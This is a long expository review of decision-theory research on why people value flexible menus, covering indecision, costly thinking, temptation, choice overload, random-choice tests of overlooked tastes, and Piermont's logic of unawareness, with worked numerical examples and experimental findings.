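An indecisive agent's ranking of menus has the same form as that of a diner who is unsure of her later taste, so an observer can't tell them apart from these rankings alone. The observer might learn more by offering a delay during which no news can arrive. An agent who is only waiting for facts would pay nothing for the delay, but an indecisive one might pay something.

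Kraus and Sagi intend their model of indecision as a theory of how people behave when they face unforeseen contingencies, not as an alternative explanation for wanting a larger menu. They argue that an agent can't be sure of her later ranking because an unforeseen event may change it. On this view, an incomplete ranking may result from incomplete foresight. But the model also fits the woman with the job offers, who may know everything relevant about teaching and the law and be undecided only because pay and free time conflict. An observer who establishes that someone's preferences are incomplete therefore still has to find out why.

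Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, had subjects choose between lotteries and let them postpone committing for a small cost. They conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". That conclusion assumes that subjects who paid to wait could not compare the lotteries. A subject who expected to feel differently about risk by the time she had to commit would also have paid, and so would one who suspected that something she hadn't thought of might change her mind. The lotteries left little to overlook, but the subjects' circumstances could change before they committed.

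Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identify indecision in a different way. In *Difficult Decisions*, they design a mechanism that identifies which choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences under uncertainty, so any choice outside this set shows that the subject cannot rank the options. They report that choices that violate Savage's theory of subjective expected utility often fall outside the set, even allowing for flexible models of complete preferences. They trace subjects' deliberate randomizing to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. If people often cannot rank options under uncertainty, indecision may well be a common reason for wanting to postpone a choice.

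### The cost of thinking

An agent may also be able to rank her options but find it tiring. The economists Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver have modelled how such people choose menus. Recall the woman with two insurance policies and every fact she needs. Suppose the policy that suits her is worth 10 to her, the other is worth 6, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The effort of working out which is right would reduce her payoff by 1. Either policy alone is worth 8 on average, but if she can choose between them she will think it over and get 10 − 1 = 9, so she strictly prefers flexibility although she has overlooked nothing.

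Her choices differ in one respect from those of an agent who is waiting for news. Suppose a third policy, C, is worth exactly 9 to her, so she is indifferent between the menus {A, B} and {C}. A coin toss will decide which menu she gets. If the coin is tossed first, the arrangement is worth 9, because both menus are. If she has to choose between A and B before the toss, the effort of thinking will be useful only half the time. Thinking then gives her ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 − 1 = 8.5, and guessing gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. She would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to have the coin tossed first.

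She violates independence, as does the diner who finds decisions tiring. If Dekel and colleagues are right, an agent who only suspected gaps in her foresight would satisfy it. Someone who wants flexibility and also pays to have the coin tossed first probably finds it an effort to think through her choices. She may also suspect gaps in her foresight, so the test can reveal a rival motive but can't show that it is the only one.

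### Choosing for its own sake

Some people value having a choice apart from what they get from it, like the diner who enjoys long menus. An observer could identify such a diner by adding an option that no surprise could make the better choice, such as the same steak at a dollar more. A diner who suspects she hasn't foreseen everything may want to keep fish on the menu even if she thinks it worse than steak in every circumstance she can describe. But no ordinary circumstance would give her a reason to pay more for the same steak. If she would give something up to have the steak listed at both prices, she values the number of options rather than what they might do for her.

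In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the practical benefit of choosing in another way. They recruited 1,422 people online. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, while the experimenters adjusted a prize in one of them to estimate the amount at which she was indifferent. Then they offered her two lotteries that she should find equally good, and measured what she would pay to choose between them herself rather than let someone else choose. Since she has no reason to care which lottery she gets, any amount she pays is for making the choice herself.

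Of these people, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. The average payment was 5.0% of the expected value of the decision. Errors in measuring a person's point of indifference could have produced a false preference for choosing, so Freundt and colleagues looked separately at the 49% of subjects with the most consistent choices, who paid 5.6%. They estimate that the remaining practical benefit of choosing was below 1% for this group. When subjects could leave the decision to a coin instead of a person, the average payment fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay. People seem to have been paying partly to avoid having another person decide for them.

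This experiment varied who makes the choice but kept the number of options the same, so it bears most directly on the manager who wants discretion because she likes being in charge. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found the same kind of preference in general population samples from nine countries, with large differences between countries. This preference may explain some of the demand for Flex among Dean and McNeill's workers, but it would not explain why those who paid for Flex over High had been four times as likely to stop at the low target.

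*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) studies menu size through a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants compared 15 pairs of hospital menus on behalf of two identical patients. For each pair they said which menu gave more freedom of choice, which had the best hospital, and which was better overall. Ferreira and colleagues count a participant as attaching intrinsic value to freedom if she says that menu x gives more freedom than menu y and that the best hospital on y is at least as good as the best on x, but still judges x better overall.

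More than 80% of participants did this at least once, but that is a lenient standard with so many comparisons. It is more informative that they did it in 48% of the cases where it was possible. Most judged how much freedom a menu gives as if by counting its hospitals, but put more weight on quality when judging which menu was better overall. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a preference for flexibility in Kreps's sense does not drive their results. The participants ranked menus for other people, at no cost to themselves, so the survey is better evidence of what they approve of than of what they would pay for.

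### Temptation

The dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts doesn't satisfy the preference for flexibility at all. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published the standard model of such people in 2001. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, explains it with a choice between an apple and a brownie. Each item has a utility u, which measures how much the agent wants it when she has nothing else to choose from, and a temptation value v. A menu A is worth

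V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with both maxima taken over the items in A.

When the agent chooses from the menu, she maximizes u + v, a compromise between what she wants and what tempts her. Because of the subtracted term, the most tempting item on the menu lowers her utility even if she doesn't choose it.

Let the apple have u = 4 and v = 0, and the brownie u = 1 and v = 2. Then {apple} is worth 4 and {brownie} is worth (1 + 2) − 2 = 1. From the menu with both she picks the apple, because its u + v is 4 and the brownie's is 3, but resisting the brownie lowers the menu's value from 4 to 2. If the brownie's v were 5, she would pick the brownie, and the menu with both would be worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as {brownie}.

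Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom, *set betweenness*, requires that if A is at least as good as B, the combined menu lies between them:

A ⪰ A ∪ B ⪰ B.

Their formula always satisfies the axiom. If the item she would pick from the combined menu and the most tempting item are both on the same original menu, the combined menu is worth the same as that menu. If they are on different menus, say her pick on A and the greatest temptation on B, the combined menu is no better than A, which offers the same pick with no more temptation, and no worse than B, which has the same temptation and no better pick. An agent who satisfies the axiom therefore never has a strict preference for flexibility.

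A person may both expect surprises and struggle with temptation, and the temptation can hide the effect of expecting surprises. The investor who suspected that something might go wrong in Haiti valued his best contingent plan at 6.5, and the plan with the option to invest at 8.25. Suppose he is also a gambler, and the effort of resisting the investment on days when it looks bad lowers the value of having the option by 2 on average. The plan with the option is then worth only 6.25, so he prefers the plan alone, although his suspicion is as strong as before. A contract that forces him to invest is worth −45. His ranking satisfies set betweenness, and an observer who saw only how he ranks these three contracts could not detect his wish for flexibility.

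With enough menus of lotteries, the observer could do better because he could identify the investor's positive and negative states separately, but few real datasets include enough of these menus.

Toussaert tested the model on 120 subjects in a laboratory at New York University. Each wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. In the main task, subjects watched a number that changed every second, usually for 45 minutes, and earned $2 for each of five prompts they answered correctly. Reading the winning story during the task meant giving up the pay for one prompt. Subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access to it, and the freedom to decide during the task. Toussaert gave each subject the flexible menu with probability one half, whatever their ranking, to see what people did with a freedom they had not wanted.

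The most common ranking, chosen by 43 subjects (36%), put no access first, the flexible menu second and certain access last. This is the ranking of the woman who resists the brownie. Of the 27 in this group who were later free to read the story, only one did. But someone unsure whether she will give in would also put the flexible menu in the middle, even if resisting took no effort. Toussaert therefore asked subjects what they expected to do. Only one of the 43 expected to read the story, which counts against uncertainty as the explanation.

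There was some sign that resisting the story hurt performance. Of the subjects with the flexible menu, 32% answered all five prompts correctly, against 52% of those without access to the story. The difference shrinks a little after adjusting for subjects' rankings and is then only marginally significant, and Toussaert warns that the study had too few subjects to measure small differences. Raio and Glimcher (2021) also found that people will pay to avoid temptation. In their five studies, the amount people would pay appeared to depend on incentives, stress and how much the strength of the temptation varies.

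Even in an experiment designed to produce temptation, 41 of Toussaert's 120 subjects (34%) ranked the flexible menu strictly first, which violates set betweenness. Only 22 of them would give up any money or do any extra minutes of the task to get it instead of their second choice, so their preference was weaker than the ranking suggests. They also don't seem to have been very unsure what they would do, since 22 of the 25 who ranked no access second expected someone with their ranking not to read the story. Toussaert notes that the pattern is still what one would expect from people with uncertain tastes, because some in each group expected to read it and others did not.

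### Menus that seem too long

People may also dislike a larger menu even when nothing on it tempts them. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) elicited people's valuations of menus that differed in size and composition. Their earlier working paper, *On attitude towards choice*, describes the measure as willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a subject would give up a menu. People valued a menu significantly less than their preferred item on it, and adding an inferior option lowered the menu's value. These findings contradict the standard rule and also the weaker assumption of preference for flexibility.

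Le Lec and Tarroux also found that a menu was worth more when its inferior options were better. Temptation does not readily explain this, because a more attractive alternative should be harder to resist. They suggest that people may fear making a bad choice from the menu, or may value the menu as a whole without working out what they would pick. Suppose an apple is worth 4 and a brownie 1. Someone who expects to pick the wrong one a tenth of the time values the menu with both at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and someone who just averages the items values it at 2.5. In both cases, a better brownie would raise the menu's value, and that value lies between the values of the two items offered alone, as it does for a person who is tempted. If the person who fears mistakes also suspected that an unforeseen circumstance might make him want the brownie, but valued that possibility at less than 0.3, he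 would still prefer to commit to the apple.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, in which people often favoured the larger menu even when its best option was no better than the smaller menu's. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings. Le Lec and Tarroux's subjects could restrict their own choices and had reason to fear their own mistakes, whereas the survey participants judged restrictions on other people. If they are right, attitudes to menus in general would be a poor guide to what someone will pay for her own options.

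Dislike of large menus may be more common than most studies suggest. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue that existing tests are too weak to detect it reliably. They base stronger tests on the random utility model, in which a person always picks the best available option according to a ranking that may change from one occasion to the next. In that model, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be picked, but someone overwhelmed by a long menu may choose a familiar option more often. Applying these tests to new experimental data, they find strong evidence of overload.

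### Committing in front of other people

Sometimes an agent gives up options because someone else will see this and respond to it. A café owner fears that a chain will open next door. If the chain stays out, she will make 10. If it opens, she will make 5 by keeping her prices and 2 by cutting them, and the chain will lose money only if she cuts them. If she is free to choose, the chain knows that she will keep her prices, so it opens and she makes 5. If she signs a contract that binds her to cut prices when a competitor opens, the chain stays out and she makes 10.

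Suppose she also suspects that something she hasn't thought of might happen, and this raises the value of staying free by 3, to 8. She still signs the contract. An observer could discover her reason by offering her the same contracts in secret. If the chain can't see what she has signed, signing can't keep it out, and she will prefer to stay free. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem when a subject's menu affects nobody else, but it matters for evidence from firms, whose contracts are often visible to competitors and trading partners.

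### Varying what people are unaware of

None of the experiments described here varied what subjects were unaware of while holding the risks they could foresee fixed. Dean and McNeill instead added a risk that their subjects knew about. Toussaert's subjects were aware of a gap in their knowledge, since they knew that there was a story but not what it said, but all of them had this gap. The data therefore support the claim that many people will pay a little for flexibility and that more will do so when they foresee a risk. We can't infer from the data what share of the payments, if any, comes from a suspicion of unforeseen contingencies.

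An experimenter could adapt the adding task to find out. Special rules might apply in the last session, and all subjects would get the same list of possible rules and work under the same contracts. One group would be told that the list is complete, and another that it leaves some rules out. If the group with the incomplete list paid more for Flex, that would show that people will pay extra for flexibility when they suspect that rules are missing.

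But that group also faces more risk, so the comparison would mix unawareness with ordinary uncertainty about pay and effort. The experimenter could tell another group how the missing rules would change the number of sums required, and with what probabilities, but not what the rules are. If subjects with the incomplete list paid the same as this group, they could be treating the gap as a foreseen risk to their payoffs, as on the literal reading of the states. If they paid a different amount, they might merely have guessed different probabilities. Telling subjects that a list is incomplete may also hint that they ought to want flexibility, but if the experimenter says nothing, they may not suspect that anything is missing.

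## Overlooked contingencies: comparing menu choice with later choice

A diner who has never imagined wanting salad is indifferent between the menus {steak} and {steak, salad}. So is a diner who has considered salad and knows she will never want it. No ranking of menus can distinguish the two, because a possibility that an agent has overlooked adds nothing to the value she places on any menu today. They differ only in what they later order, since the diner who overlooked salad will sometimes choose it.

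Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, build a theory on this difference. Their observer knows how the agent ranks menus and how often she later picks each item from each menu. The observer could instead assume a correct list of states and check her ranking against it, but Kreps derived states from choices to avoid assuming such a list.

### Two data sets, two sets of tastes

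In Ahn and Sarver's model, a menu is a finite set of lotteries. The ranking of menus has an additive representation with a finite set S of subjective states and positive weights, which Ahn and Sarver interpret as probabilities. To get a finite S, the *Supplement to "Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice"* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) adds one axiom to those of Dekel and colleagues. The axiom requires that, for some number K, every menu contains a menu of at most K lotteries that is just as good. For example, a diner with three possible tastes needs at most three dishes from any menu, a favourite for each taste.

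The other data set consists of choice frequencies ρ(β, x), the share of evenings on which she picks lottery β when she has menu x. Gul and Pesendorfer worked out which choice frequencies could come from an agent whose taste varies at random. Each evening she has a taste t, drawn from a set T with fixed probabilities, and she picks the lottery that is best under t. A further random draw breaks any ties. Ties aside, ρ(β, x) is the total probability of the tastes under which β is the best lottery in x.

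The frequencies have to satisfy these axioms:

- *Monotonicity.* Adding options to a menu never makes an existing one more likely to be picked.
- *Linearity.* If the observer mixes every lottery on the menu with the same lottery in the same proportion, the frequencies stay the same.
- *Extremeness.* She never picks a lottery that is an average of others on the menu.
- *Mixture continuity.* If the observer gradually changes the weights in a mixture of two menus, the frequencies change gradually too.
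- *Finiteness.* Apart from ties, she picks at most K different lotteries from any menu.

The observer now has two sets of the agent's tastes. S contains the tastes the agent anticipates, inferred from her ranking of menus, and T contains the tastes she turns out to have, inferred from her orders. The assumptions so far allow S and T to differ.

### The axioms that link them

Ahn and Sarver's Axiom 1 is that an option worth paying for must sometimes get used:

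If x ∪ {β} ≻ x, then ρ(β, x ∪ {β}) > 0.

For agents who satisfy the axioms above, Axiom 1 is equivalent to a condition that Ahn and Sarver call *consequentialism*: if two menus lead to the same choice frequencies, the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose Axiom 1 holds and two menus produce the same frequencies. The items she sometimes picks are then the same for both menus. Adding the items she never picks, one at a time, can't make a menu strictly better, so each menu is as good as the menu of items she does pick. Conversely, suppose consequentialism holds. If she never picks β from x ∪ {β}, her choice frequencies are the same as with x, so the two menus are equally good.

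A diner who likes long menus for their own sake violates Axiom 1, because she values having dishes on the menu that she never orders. A diner who finds it hard to resist dessert violates consequentialism, because having dessert on the menu makes her evening worse even when she doesn't order it.

Axiom 2 goes in the other direction. It says that if she would still sometimes pick β after any small enough change to β and to the rest of the menu, then x ∪ {β} ≻ x. The condition on small changes rules out ties. If a restaurant lists the same steak twice, she may order either one, but she would lose nothing if the restaurant removed one of them. If she orders salad only to break a tie with steak, some tiny change to the menu would stop her ordering it, such as replacing the salad with a lottery that gives salad 99 times in 100 and otherwise a dish that she always likes less.

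Ahn and Sarver's main theorem concerns an agent whose ranking and frequencies each have a representation of the kind described above. She satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if the same states, probabilities and utilities can represent both. The proof uses a menu on which each taste in S and T has its own favourite. With three items, the lotteries form a triangle, and the menu can be built from a small circle around the triangle's centre. Each taste's favourite lottery on the circle is the point farthest in the direction in which its utility rises fastest, so different tastes have different favourites. The menu consists of these favourites.

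Removing the favourite of an anticipated taste s makes the menu strictly worse today. Axiom 1 then implies that she sometimes picks that lottery, and only the taste s would lead her to do so, so s belongs to T. Conversely, she sometimes picks the favourite of each actual taste t, and would still do so after a small change to the menu. Axiom 2 then implies that having it makes the menu strictly better today, so t belongs to S.

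### Separating probability from intensity

A ranking of menus reveals only the product of a taste's probability and its intensity. The frequencies of later choices reveal how often the diner wants steak, but not how much she would mind going without it. Ahn and Sarver show that the two data sets together determine both probability and intensity.

The two diners made the same bookings, although one expected to want steak nine times in ten and the other only one time in ten. For both, the products of probability and utility were 0.9 for steak and 0.1 for chicken. If the observer now sees a diner with these bookings order steak on 90% of evenings, her utilities are 0.9/0.9 = 1 for steak and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for chicken. If she orders it on only 10%, they are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Observing the orders therefore makes the probabilities unique, and the utilities unique except for a constant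 in each state and one scale that all the states share. So the observer can say how much utility each diner would lose if the kitchen ran out of chicken on an evening when she wanted it. The first would lose 1 and the second 1/9.

This calculation assumes that she expected each taste as often as it occurs. Axioms 1 and 2 test only whether she anticipated the right *set* of tastes. A third diner might expect to want steak nine times in ten, with a utility of 1 for either dish, and then want it only one time in ten. Her bookings and orders would match the second diner's exactly, and the observer would credit her with accurate beliefs and a strong preference for steak. Ahn and Sarver argue that tying beliefs to observed frequencies is a better convention than the usual one, which assumes that utilities are the same in every state. But it is still a convention, and it hides mistakes about how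 likely a taste is.

An observer can detect such mistakes if the agent's taste is fixed and only her information varies. Lu (2015) studies this case in *Random Choice and Private Information*. Suppose a risk-neutral trader can open an outdoor stall, which pays 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it is wet, or an indoor stall, which always pays 4. Each morning she learns something about the weather that the observer doesn't. On half the mornings she becomes 90% sure that it will be dry, and on the other half only 10% sure. Her best option is worth 9 on the first kind of morning and 4 on the second.

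The observer adds a sure payment to the menu and varies its size. She always opens a stall if the payment is below 4, does so half the time if it is between 4 and 9, and never does if it is above 9. Adding up these probabilities over all the payments gives 4 × 1 + 5 × ½ = 6.5, which is the average value of the menu to her. If she valued it at only 5 in advance, which is what the outdoor stall is worth without any information, then she did not expect to learn anything useful. Lu calls this *prospective underconfidence*. An agent who pays for a large menu because she expects to learn something, but then makes the same choice every time, shows the opposite bias, prospective overconfidence.

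### An overlooked taste for salad

If the agent satisfies Axiom 1 but not necessarily Axiom 2, every taste she anticipates does occur, but others may occur too. Ahn and Sarver prove that satisfying Axiom 1 is equivalent to having what they call an *unforeseen contingencies representation*, in which S, the set of tastes she anticipates, is a subset of T, the set of tastes that occur. She values menus as if only the tastes in S were possible, and weighs them in proportion to how often they occur.

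Suppose a diner ranks {steak} and {steak, salad} equal today, and ranks {salad} below both. Later, when she has both dishes in front of her, she orders salad on 20% of evenings, and small changes to the menu don't stop her. Let her utilities be:

| | Steak mood (80% of evenings) | Salad mood (20% of evenings) |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 |
| Salad | 4 | 7 |

She anticipates only the steak mood. If she correctly anticipated both moods, {steak} would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, {salad} 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6, and the menu with both 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4.

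| Menu | Value she assigns today | Value with correct anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 10 | 8.4 |
| {salad} | 4 | 4.6 |
| {steak, salad} | 10 | 9.4 |

The option of salad is worth 1 to her, but she would pay nothing for it. If the steak house is cheaper by the equivalent of 0.4, she books there and ends up 0.6 worse off on average. She also overrates both restaurants that serve steak, because she ignores the evenings when she won't want it.

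The observer can't fill in the whole table. He can infer from her orders that the salad mood occurs on 20% of evenings, but not how much better salad is than steak in that mood. Only her ranking of menus could reveal that, and it doesn't reflect the salad mood at all. The difference might be 5, as here, or 0.05. He can therefore conclude that she overlooked something, but not how much worse off this left her.

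### Too little flexibility

In the salad example, the sign of an unforeseen contingency is that the diner fails to pay for an option she later uses. This is the reverse of the sign Kreps proposed, a preference for flexibility. Kreps had in mind an agent who is introspectively unaware, whereas the diner who overlooks her salad mood is naive. An observer who measured foresight by how much flexibility a person wants would wrongly take her indifference to a longer menu as confidence that she had thought of everything.

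Comparing S with T gives four possible results:

| Anticipated tastes S and actual tastes T | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| S equals T | She pays for exactly the options she sometimes uses |
| T contains S and more | She uses some options she would not have paid for |
| S contains T and more | She pays for some options she never uses |
| Each contains a taste that the other lacks | She does both |

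Ahn and Sarver present this as progress on whether an agent represented by a list of future tastes really foresees them, a question Dekel and colleagues had left open. Their claim that the representation is "literally correct" if S equals T seems too strong. Suppose a diner has never pictured herself wanting salad but has a vague sense that she might not always want steak, so she prefers the restaurant that serves both. Her ranking gives the salad mood positive weight, S equals T, and the observer records the mood as foreseen, though he knows only that she chooses as if she had foreseen it. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge in a footnote that an agent might partly sense that her understanding is incomplete, but they leave that case aside.

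Partial awareness also complicates the case in which S contains more than T, where an agent pays for options she never uses. One suggested explanation is that she values freedom of choice for its own sake. But a traveller who always buys a refundable ticket, in case something happens that he can't specify, may never need to return one. His choices would then look the same as those of someone who just likes having the right to cancel.

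The two data sets also don't distinguish a taste the agent overlooked from one she considered and wrongly ruled out. A diner who has considered whether she might ever want salad, and is certain she won't, makes the same bookings as one who never considered it. An empty remark like the one that made Hal think of phone z could distinguish them, since only the diner who never considered salad has a reason to change her ranking when she hears that she might or might not want it one day.

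The same ambiguity affects events that an outsider can check. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) models an observer who sees which act an agent picks and which objective state follows. The observer infers the agent's possible beliefs from her choices and compares them with what happens. An axiom called *No Unforeseen Contingencies* requires that whenever a state follows a choice, at least one of the beliefs that could explain the choice gives that state positive probability. An investor whose choices show that he gives a revolution probability zero would violate the axiom if revolutions sometimes followed his investments. Duraj imposes it so that his agents, whose beliefs may be wrong, never receive hard evidence of the error. But "unforeseen" here means "given probability zero", the definition that Dekel and colleagues rejected in their 1998 survey.

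### Mistakes, lasting changes and mixed data

The diner's salad orders, a fifth of the total, could be mistakes. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke 2018) models an agent who has one true preference and whose choices are random because she makes errors. A special case is the logit rule, under which the chance of picking an item is proportional to *e* raised to its utility. If the utility of steak always exceeds that of salad by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), steak is four times as likely as salad, and the diner orders salad on 20% of evenings without ever wanting it. If she doesn't expect to make mistakes, she ranks {steak} and {steak, salad} equal, as the naive diner does. But here she has no salad mood to overlook, and she would be better off at the steak house, where she can't order salad by mistake.

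More choice data can separate these explanations. Suppose the menu also includes a lottery that gives steak or salad with equal probability. Its utility is halfway between those of the two dishes, so under the logit rule the chances of steak, the lottery and salad are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. A diner with two moods never picks the lottery, because in each mood one of the dishes is better. Choosing the lottery often would therefore violate extremeness and point to error. This test would not detect some errors, though. If she has a sudden craving for salad on one evening in five and always regrets giving in, her orders are the same as if she had a genuine taste for salad. The observer has to decide whether the craving counts as a taste before he can say that she undervalued the longer menu.

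Her tastes may also change permanently. Suppose she orders steak every evening for four months, then reads something about cattle farming and orders salad every evening in the fifth. Salad makes up 20% of her orders over the whole period, as it would if her mood varied from day to day and she wanted salad one evening in five, so pooled frequencies don't distinguish the two cases. She may well have failed to foresee the change, but she didn't overlook a mood that was there all along, and she would have been right to leave salad out of a forecast for the first four months. Duraj's model allows choice frequencies to depend on the agent's earlier choices, so an observer can recover how her tastes are linked over time.

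A related problem arises when the data pool many people. Lu notes that random choice can describe a group in which each member has private information. If one diner in five always wants salad and knows it, a group can order salad 20% of the time without anyone having overlooked anything. The observer would need to compare each person's ranking with her own orders. Dean and McNeill estimated choice frequencies for groups of workers rather than for individuals, and found that those who used an option had mostly been willing to pay for it. Among subjects who used the low target, 96% strictly preferred Flex to High, and among those who used the high target, 83% strictly preferred Flex to Low. These percentages exclude indifferent subjects, as the caveat about ties suggests. But this could also exclude people who had overlooked an option, because they would be indifferent too.

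Someone may also foresee the salad mood and still not pay to have salad on the menu, because a longer menu has a drawback that offsets the gain. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a decision maker who suffers regret if she learns, once the state of the world is revealed, that an option she passed up was better. If a diner expects to gain 1 from having salad available and to lose 1 through regret, she is indifferent between the menus, although she has foreseen everything. Ahn and Sarver exclude such agents by assuming that a larger menu is never worse. An observer can check that assumption by looking for menus that she would pay to shorten, since the gain and the loss are unlikely to cancel out every time.

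### What the agent learns from her own orders

Ahn and Sarver themselves raise the objection that an agent learns. Once the diner has wanted salad, she knows that she can want it, so her ranking of menus may change while the observer is still collecting data. Any test of the axioms needs many observations, but after an evening when the overlooked mood occurs, her menu choices may no longer show that she had overlooked it. Ahn and Sarver concede this but reply that the problem seems "endemic to any choice-based model of unforeseen contingencies".

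This problem is less serious for the orders than for the ranking. An observer could elicit her whole ranking of menus before the first dinner, and after that he needs only her orders. They depend on what she wants each evening, which need not change because she has learned that she sometimes wants salad, though it might if eating salad gives her a taste for it. Eliciting the ranking may still change it, because being asked to compare {steak} with {steak, salad} may make her think of the evenings when she would want salad. If it does, she will pay for the longer menu, and the observer will find no sign that she had overlooked anything.

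## Refusing every contingent plan as evidence of unawareness

A ranking of menus doesn't show whether an agent suspects that she has overlooked something, and comparing the ranking with her later choices mostly identifies people who suspected nothing. Dekel and colleagues wrote in 1998 and again in 2001 that an "Ellsbergian" example was missing, meaning behaviour that is a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies but that models with subjective states rule out.

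### The missing example

In Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No probabilities fit both choices, but both make sense for someone averse to *ambiguity*, who avoids bets whose odds she doesn't know.

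Dekel and colleagues suspected that ambiguity was also why nobody had found a counterpart for unforeseen contingencies. Someone may choose cautiously because she doesn't know all the states, or because she knows them but not their probabilities. Suppose an agent values each menu by its worst case over her subjective states. This looks like strong aversion to unforeseen contingencies, but the formula closely resembles a standard model of ambiguity aversion, in which the agent knows all the states and is pessimistic about their probabilities. The survey raises the possibility that no formal distinction exists between the two.

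In 2001 Dekel and colleagues suggested that the most interesting possibility was to relax an assumption built into the structure of their model, that the agent knows all the feasible actions. Their diner may not know which dish she will want but knows every dish she could order, whereas real people also overlook things they could do.

Hal, who has never heard of phone z, is in this position. Piermont uses his case to propose a test. Suppose Hal's mother, Avril, will buy the phone for him in six months, and he has to give her instructions today. If he is only unsure about prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each combination of prices. If he suspects there are phones he hasn't heard of, he can't write instructions that are sure to get him the phone he would have chosen himself, because that phone may be one he can't name. He may therefore pay to delay his choice even though he could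 commit to any contingent plan.

### Saying that something is missing

To make this precise, Piermont separates what follows from a person's information from what she can act on:

- *Implicit knowledge.* She implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state she considers possible.
- *Awareness.* She is aware of some objects and not others, and she is aware of a statement if she is aware of every object that it names.
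- *Explicit knowledge.* She explicitly knows a statement if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

Suppose Hal considers two states possible, in which the phones have these utilities for him:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone x | 1 | 0 |
| Phone y | 0 | 1 |
| Phone z | 2 | 2 |

Phone z is best in both states, so Hal implicitly knows that he would prefer it. But if he is aware only of x and y, he doesn't explicitly know this and can't act on it. He can say only that he doesn't know which of x and y he prefers.

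An observer can't tell from Hal's current ranking of phones whether Hal is unaware of something. Piermont proves that any transitive ranking, complete or not, could belong to someone who is aware of everything or to someone who isn't. To detect unawareness, the observer needs to see Hal's choices about the future.

Separating implicit from explicit knowledge also avoids a problem with the usual economic model, in which people know whatever is true in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues showed that, under three assumptions, nobody in this model can be unaware of anything. They assumed that someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it, and that she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. They also assumed that nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a specific possibility. Let U be the statement "Hal is unaware of phone z". If U is true,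 Hal is also unaware of U, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know U. But Hal can never know U, so "Hal doesn't know U" is true in every state, and in the usual model he must know it. This is a contradiction, so Hal can't be unaware of phone z.

The argument fails in Piermont's logic because Hal explicitly knows that a statement is true only if he is aware of everything it refers to. A statement about phone z can therefore be true in every state without Hal explicitly knowing it.

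Hal still has to be able to suspect that he has missed something. He can know "there is something I am unaware of", because this names no particular object, but he can't know "I am unaware of phone z", since he would have to be aware of phone z to know it. To express the first statement, the logic needs quantifiers, which are phrases such as "there is an object such that". Piermont adapts a logic with quantifiers over objects from Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung. In it, the set of objects that exist can differ from one state to another, so Hal can also be unsure whether he has missed anything.

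### When a plan is acceptable

A contingent plan is a finite list of conditions, each paired with an item. When the time comes, the agent will explicitly know exactly one of the conditions, and she gets the item paired with it. Let c(φ) be the item paired with condition φ, and let K₀ and K₁ stand for what she explicitly knows today and later. The plan is *acceptable* if, for every condition φ on the list,

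K₀[if K₁φ, then c(φ) is available and there is no item a for which K₁(a ≻ c(φ))].

In other words, she knows today that, whatever she learns, she won't then know of anything better than what the plan gives her.

Suppose for the moment that only phones w, x and y exist and that Hal knows it. Their utilities depend on which of three cases turns out to be true:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
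| Phone x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone w | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Phone y | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By the time of the purchase, Hal will know whether case 1 is true but won't be able to tell case 2 from case 3. The plan "x in case 1, otherwise w" is acceptable even though phone y would be better in case 3, because he won't know that he is in case 3. The plan "w in every case" is unacceptable, because in case 1 he will know that x is better. An acceptable plan therefore needs conditions that reflect everything he will learn.

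This is a lenient standard, since Hal would have to accept w even if he thought case 3 far more likely than case 2. Piermont also considers agents who use probabilities and require the item with the highest expected utility, and the results below hold for them too.

### What a refusal implies

Piermont has three main results.

*An agent who is aware of everything always has an acceptable plan.* The theorem assumes finitely many states and a best item in each. There are then only finitely many things Hal might know when the time comes, and if he is aware of everything, he can describe each one. For each, he picks a state he would still consider possible and names the best phone in that state. He can't later know that another phone is better, because he won't be able to rule out that state.

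An agent who is not aware of everything may find every plan unacceptable. Suppose the shop will sell either phones x and y or phones x, y and z, and Hal will find out which before he buys. He likes z best, then y, then x, but today he has heard only of x and y. If z turns out to be on sale, the only acceptable plan is one that names z, and he can't name it.

*An agent who finds every plan unacceptable knows that she may be unaware of something.* Otherwise she would be certain that she was aware of every item in every state she considers possible. She would then be in the same position as an agent who is aware of everything, and would have an acceptable plan.

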